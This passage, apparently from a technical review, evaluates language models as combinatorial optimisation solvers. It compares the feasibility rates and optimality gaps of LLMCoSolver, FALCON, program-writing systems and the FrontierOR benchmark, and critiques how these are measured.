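| Crew assignment | 1 | 0 | 7.04% |

Language models can reliably find feasible answers without finding the best ones. In facility location, the models usually satisfied every constraint, but their best answer was 0.80% above the optimum. Tso and colleagues think the models follow sensible rules, such as opening cheap facilities and assigning nearby customers to them, without calculating the exact trade-offs.

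Among feasible answers, shift scheduling and bin packing both have a median gap of 0%, but the models found feasible answers far more reliably in scheduling. If infeasible answers are included and ranked below every feasible one, the median of all 120 scheduling answers is still within 1% of the optimum. The median bin-packing answer is infeasible, so its gap is undefined.

Some of the failures may come from how the problems are worded. In project planning, all six models, from three companies, made tasks too short on nearly every instance. Tso and colleagues interpret this as a misunderstanding of the problem, but such a consistent error may mean the instructions are unclear, for example about whether a task's last period counts towards its duration. In bin packing, the most common error was naming bins that don't exist, such as "b2-1", which looks like a label for one copy of bin b2.

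The small gaps could also be misleading. In some tasks any feasible answer is close to optimal, so a gap near zero is weak evidence of how well a model optimises. Tso and colleagues are working on a way to tighten the limits in these tasks.

### Why gaps over feasible answers are flattering

When the gap is calculated only from feasible answers, a model can improve its average by failing on hard instances. The averages over solved episodes in the PUZZLES benchmark have the same flaw. *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case in which GPT-4o-mini had a gap of 0% on the independent set problem, but only 1% of its answers were feasible.

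The reverse happened with their own system, LLMCoSolver, where a better model had a larger gap. They built it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on seven problems. In the first stage, the model was trained to imitate specialised solvers' answers to 500,000 instances of each problem. It learned what good solutions look like but often slightly exceeded a limit, for example by overloading a vehicle.

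The second stage was reinforcement learning on at most 3,200 instances per problem. The reward for an answer in the right format is

reward = w₀ + w₁c₁ + … + wₘcₘ + α / (1 + g)

Each c is 1 if the answer satisfies that constraint and 0 otherwise, g is the optimality gap as a fraction, and α and the w's are weights. An answer in the wrong format gets zero reward. When a cost is being minimized, 1/(1 + g) is the reference cost divided by the answer's cost. This equals one minus the primal gap if the answer is no better than the reference. With a gap of 25%, the last term is 0.8α.

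The published formula also gives this last term to infeasible answers, although Jiang and colleagues write elsewhere that such answers receive 0. Under the published formula, overloading a vehicle can increase the reward by shortening the routes.

The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same instance and compares each one's reward with the group's average, much as POMO does with tours. It also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, so small differences in reward still affect the updates late in training.

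The table shows the feasibility rate and the gap of the feasible answers at each stage.

| Problem | Imitation only | With reinforcement learning | Best of 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 89%, gap 2.30% | 91%, gap 2.32% | 100%, gap 1.07% |
| Orienteering | 54%, gap 2.32% | 92%, gap 4.25% | 100%, gap 1.85% |
| Vehicle routing | 59%, gap 6.02% | 80%, gap 8.27% | 100%, gap 4.53% |
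| Independent set | 80%, gap 1.71% | 83%, gap 1.34% | 94%, gap 1.04% |
| Job shop | 100%, gap 11.01% | 100%, gap 10.94% | 100%, gap 8.20% |

In vehicle routing, reinforcement learning raises the share of instances the model solves from 59% to 80%, but the average gap also rises, from 6.02% to 8.27%. If the model still solves the original 59% equally well, an average gap of only 14.6% on the additional 21% would produce this increase. Imperfect solutions to those instances are better than none, and with failures counted as 1, the mean primal gap falls from about 0.44 to 0.26.

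Jiang and colleagues support this explanation by showing that the share of instances solved to within a given gap did not drop noticeably. Some of the increase could still be real, because the retrained model leaves more spare capacity in its vehicles, which may lengthen some routes.

Most of the solution quality seems to come from imitation. On the three problems where at least 98% of answers were feasible after imitation (vertex cover, flow shop and job shop), reinforcement learning reduced the gap by 0.1 percentage points or less. But it used less than 1% as many instances as imitation did, so a longer run might have achieved more.

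Giving the model several attempts improves feasibility as well as quality. If failures were independent, at least one of eight answers would almost always be feasible, even for the independent set problem. The actual rate is 94%, so the model fails all eight times on some graphs.

### Guaranteed feasibility with masks and repairs

*Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a system that always returns a feasible answer. A mask first gives zero probability to any token that would break the required format, for example by leaving out a bracket or using the number of a city that doesn't exist. A repair step, hand-written for each type of problem, then fixes the remaining errors. In the travelling salesman problem, it deletes repeated cities and inserts each missing one where it adds the least length to the tour.

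On the four-city square, suppose the model writes A, B, B, D. The repair step deletes the second B, leaving a loop of length 3.41. Inserting C between B and D adds 0.59, while inserting it anywhere else adds 1.41. The repaired tour is therefore A, B, C, D, with the optimal length of 4.

The guarantee holds only if the repair step always produces a valid answer. The published pseudocode for vehicle routing, taken literally, inserts every customer into every route, so the actual program presumably differs. Building a valid answer is easy for all seven of FALCON's problems, which are the same as LLMCoSolver's, but it can be much harder in practice. For example, if deliveries have time windows and the number of vehicles is fixed, even deciding whether a valid plan exists is NP-hard, so no fast repair step could always find one unless P equals NP.

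FALCON also replaces GRPO with a preference method. For each training instance, the model samples eight answers and learns to prefer the best feasible answer to each other feasible answer. The weight of each comparison is the difference in objective value divided by the average difference. If three answers are 1, 2 and 9 units worse than the best, their weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 2.25. The preference objective described for routing does not depend on the size of the difference.

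When solving an instance, FALCON draws between 8 and 64 answers and stops early if most of them agree. On the travelling salesman problem it used 18.4 answers on average, with a gap of 0.92%, compared with 0.89% when it always drew 64. (Liu and colleagues also write that this takes 40% fewer samples than a fixed eight, which can't be right if eight is the minimum.)

In vehicle routing, removing the repair step makes the gap look better, lowering it from 3.52% to 3.41%, but the feasibility rate drops from 100% to 85%. If the other answers stayed the same, the repaired ones had an average gap of about 4.1%, slightly worse than the rest but still usable.

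The next table shows how the gaps grow with the number of cities or customers. LLMCoSolver keeps the best of eight answers, and FALCON stops adaptively. Farthest insertion builds a loop by repeatedly adding the city farthest from it. The savings rule merges routes where doing so saves the most distance.

| Problem and method | 10–30 | 40–60 | 70–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman, farthest insertion | 2.27% | 4.41% | 4.86% |
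| Travelling salesman, LLMCoSolver | 0.14% | 0.70% | 1.34% |
| Travelling salesman, FALCON | 0.10% | 0.57% | 1.08% |
| Vehicle routing, savings rule | 3.95% | 5.67% | 6.12% |
| Vehicle routing, LLMCoSolver | 1.70% | 4.57% | 7.24% |
| Vehicle routing, FALCON | 1.42% | 3.71% | 6.05% |

On the largest vehicle routing instances, LLMCoSolver does worse than the savings rule, and FALCON does about as well as the rule. In job-shop scheduling, LLMCoSolver's gap rises from 2.86% on instances of up to 10×10 to 16.25% on those between 15×15 and 20×20.

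Much smaller specialised networks do as well or better. On 50-city tours, Kwon and colleagues' network had a gap of 0.64% with a single greedy attempt, similar to the language models' results with eight or more attempts. On Taillard's 15×15 scheduling instances, the best of 64 answers from LLMCoSolver had a gap of 11.3%, compared with 6.5% for Corsini and colleagues' network. The advantage of a language model is that it takes a written description and needs no new architecture for each problem.

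### Comparing language models with random answers

None of these studies includes a random policy in its main comparisons. Random text would almost never be a valid answer, so a useful baseline has to choose at random among valid options. FALCON's mask and repair step could provide such a baseline if random tokens replaced the model's choices.

The repair step's contribution can be estimated for the travelling salesman problem. If the language model named no cities, the repair step would build the whole tour by insertion. This is essentially random insertion, which had a gap of 7.65% on 50 cities in Kool and colleagues' tests. FALCON's gap at about that size is 0.57%, so the language model clearly contributes a lot. The repair step's contribution on the other problems is unknown.

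A random baseline would also have made some results for general models easier to interpret. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini gave feasible answers to 91% of travelling salesman instances, with a gap of 306%. An older model, o1, gave feasible answers to 54%, with a gap of 276%. The test instances had between 10 and 100 cities, and random tours have gaps of 172% with 20 cities and 572% with 100. The feasible tours from both models were therefore about as long as random ones. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these scores are weak evidence about current models.

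### Programs written by language models

A language model that writes a program can correct its mistakes before the final test. Feng and colleagues tested three systems of this kind on FrontierCO, following the protocol of *CO-Bench* (2025), an earlier benchmark for language models that write optimisation programs. In each system, a model writes a program, receives the program's score on practice instances and tries to improve it. FunSearch keeps many programs and develops the best ones, Self-Refine has the model repeatedly revise its own program, and ReEvo has it reflect on earlier successes and failures. The model's weights stay fixed, so the process resembles search at solving time, except that the resulting program also works on other instances.

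The table shows average primal gaps over FrontierCO's eight problems. The last two rows average the per-problem results, using the best neural solver for each problem and set.

| Method | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | 10.1% | 30.7% |
| Self-Refine | 8.2% | 22.0% |
| ReEvo | 7.3% | 19.3% |
| Best neural solvers | 18.7% | 38.4% |
| Classical solvers | 0.3% | 1.7% |

All three systems beat the neural solvers on average, even when a different neural solver is chosen for each problem. But 25 points of the neural solvers' 38.4-point gap on the hard set come from dominating set and p-median, where they solved no instances, so the averages don't show which approach is better on problems that both can solve.

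On two sets of instances, a generated program beat the classical solver. Self-Refine's program found larger independent sets than KaMIS on the easy graphs, using known techniques such as simplifying the graph first and combining good solutions. FunSearch's program beat HGS on the hard vehicle routing instances. But in Ba and colleagues' tests, AILS-II did much better than HGS on very large instances.

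On the travelling salesman problem, the generated programs fell far behind LKH-3. Feng and colleagues suggest that language models have learned many heuristics but can't reliably select the ones that will work well, so the choice varies from run to run. The practice instances may also have contributed to the gap. They had 1,000 cities, while the hard test instances had 10,000 to 10 million, so practice didn't reveal which programs would be too slow. LKH-3 is also an unusually strong baseline.

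### Programs that can call a classical solver

An agent that can call a classical solver mainly has to describe the problem correctly, since the solver can do the searching. In *FrontierOR* (2026), a separate benchmark from FrontierCO, twelve language models wrote programs for 180 problems from the research literature. The programs could use Gurobi, a classical solver, and had an hour on one processor core for each instance.

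The best model was Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Its programs found feasible answers to 69% of the large instances. They met the quality target, a solution within 1% of Gurobi's or better, on 60%, and did so at least as fast as Gurobi on 39%. They found no feasible answer on 31% of instances, and a feasible answer that missed the quality target on only 9%. Claude Opus 4.6, which was also in ConstraintBench, met the target on 44% of instances, and GPT-5.6-Sol, released in July, met it on 29%.

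A solution that matches Gurobi's may still be far from the optimum, because about half of the reference solutions are not proved optimal. For those, the median gap between Gurobi's solution and its bound on the optimum is 24.3%.

On the 50 hardest problems, Claude Fable 5's programs met the quality target less often (53% of instances) but met the quality and speed targets together more often (51%). Gurobi used most or all of its hour on nearly all of these instances, so the programs could easily be at least as fast.

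Letting a system revise the programs brought large improvements. The best system, CORAL, whose developers include several members of the *FrontierOR* team, tried 20 versions of each program and tested them on one instance per problem. On four other instances of each problem, the share of results within 1% of Gurobi's rose from 54% to 80%. The share reached 98% on the instances used for development, so some of the improvement did not carry over to the others. On 7 of the 50 problems, the revised program did worse than the original on the combined measure of quality and speed.

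*The FrontierOR Challenge* (Wang, Hajek and colleagues, 2026) announces a competition on such problems for January and February 2027. An infeasible answer will score 0, and a feasible one will score the ratio between its objective and the reference. One track will run the submitted programs with open-source software only, and the other will accept solutions found with any software, including commercial solvers. Wang and colleagues will not compare the two tracks. But the open-source track provides OR-Tools, which includes CP-SAT, so a program there can also leave much of the search to a classical solver.
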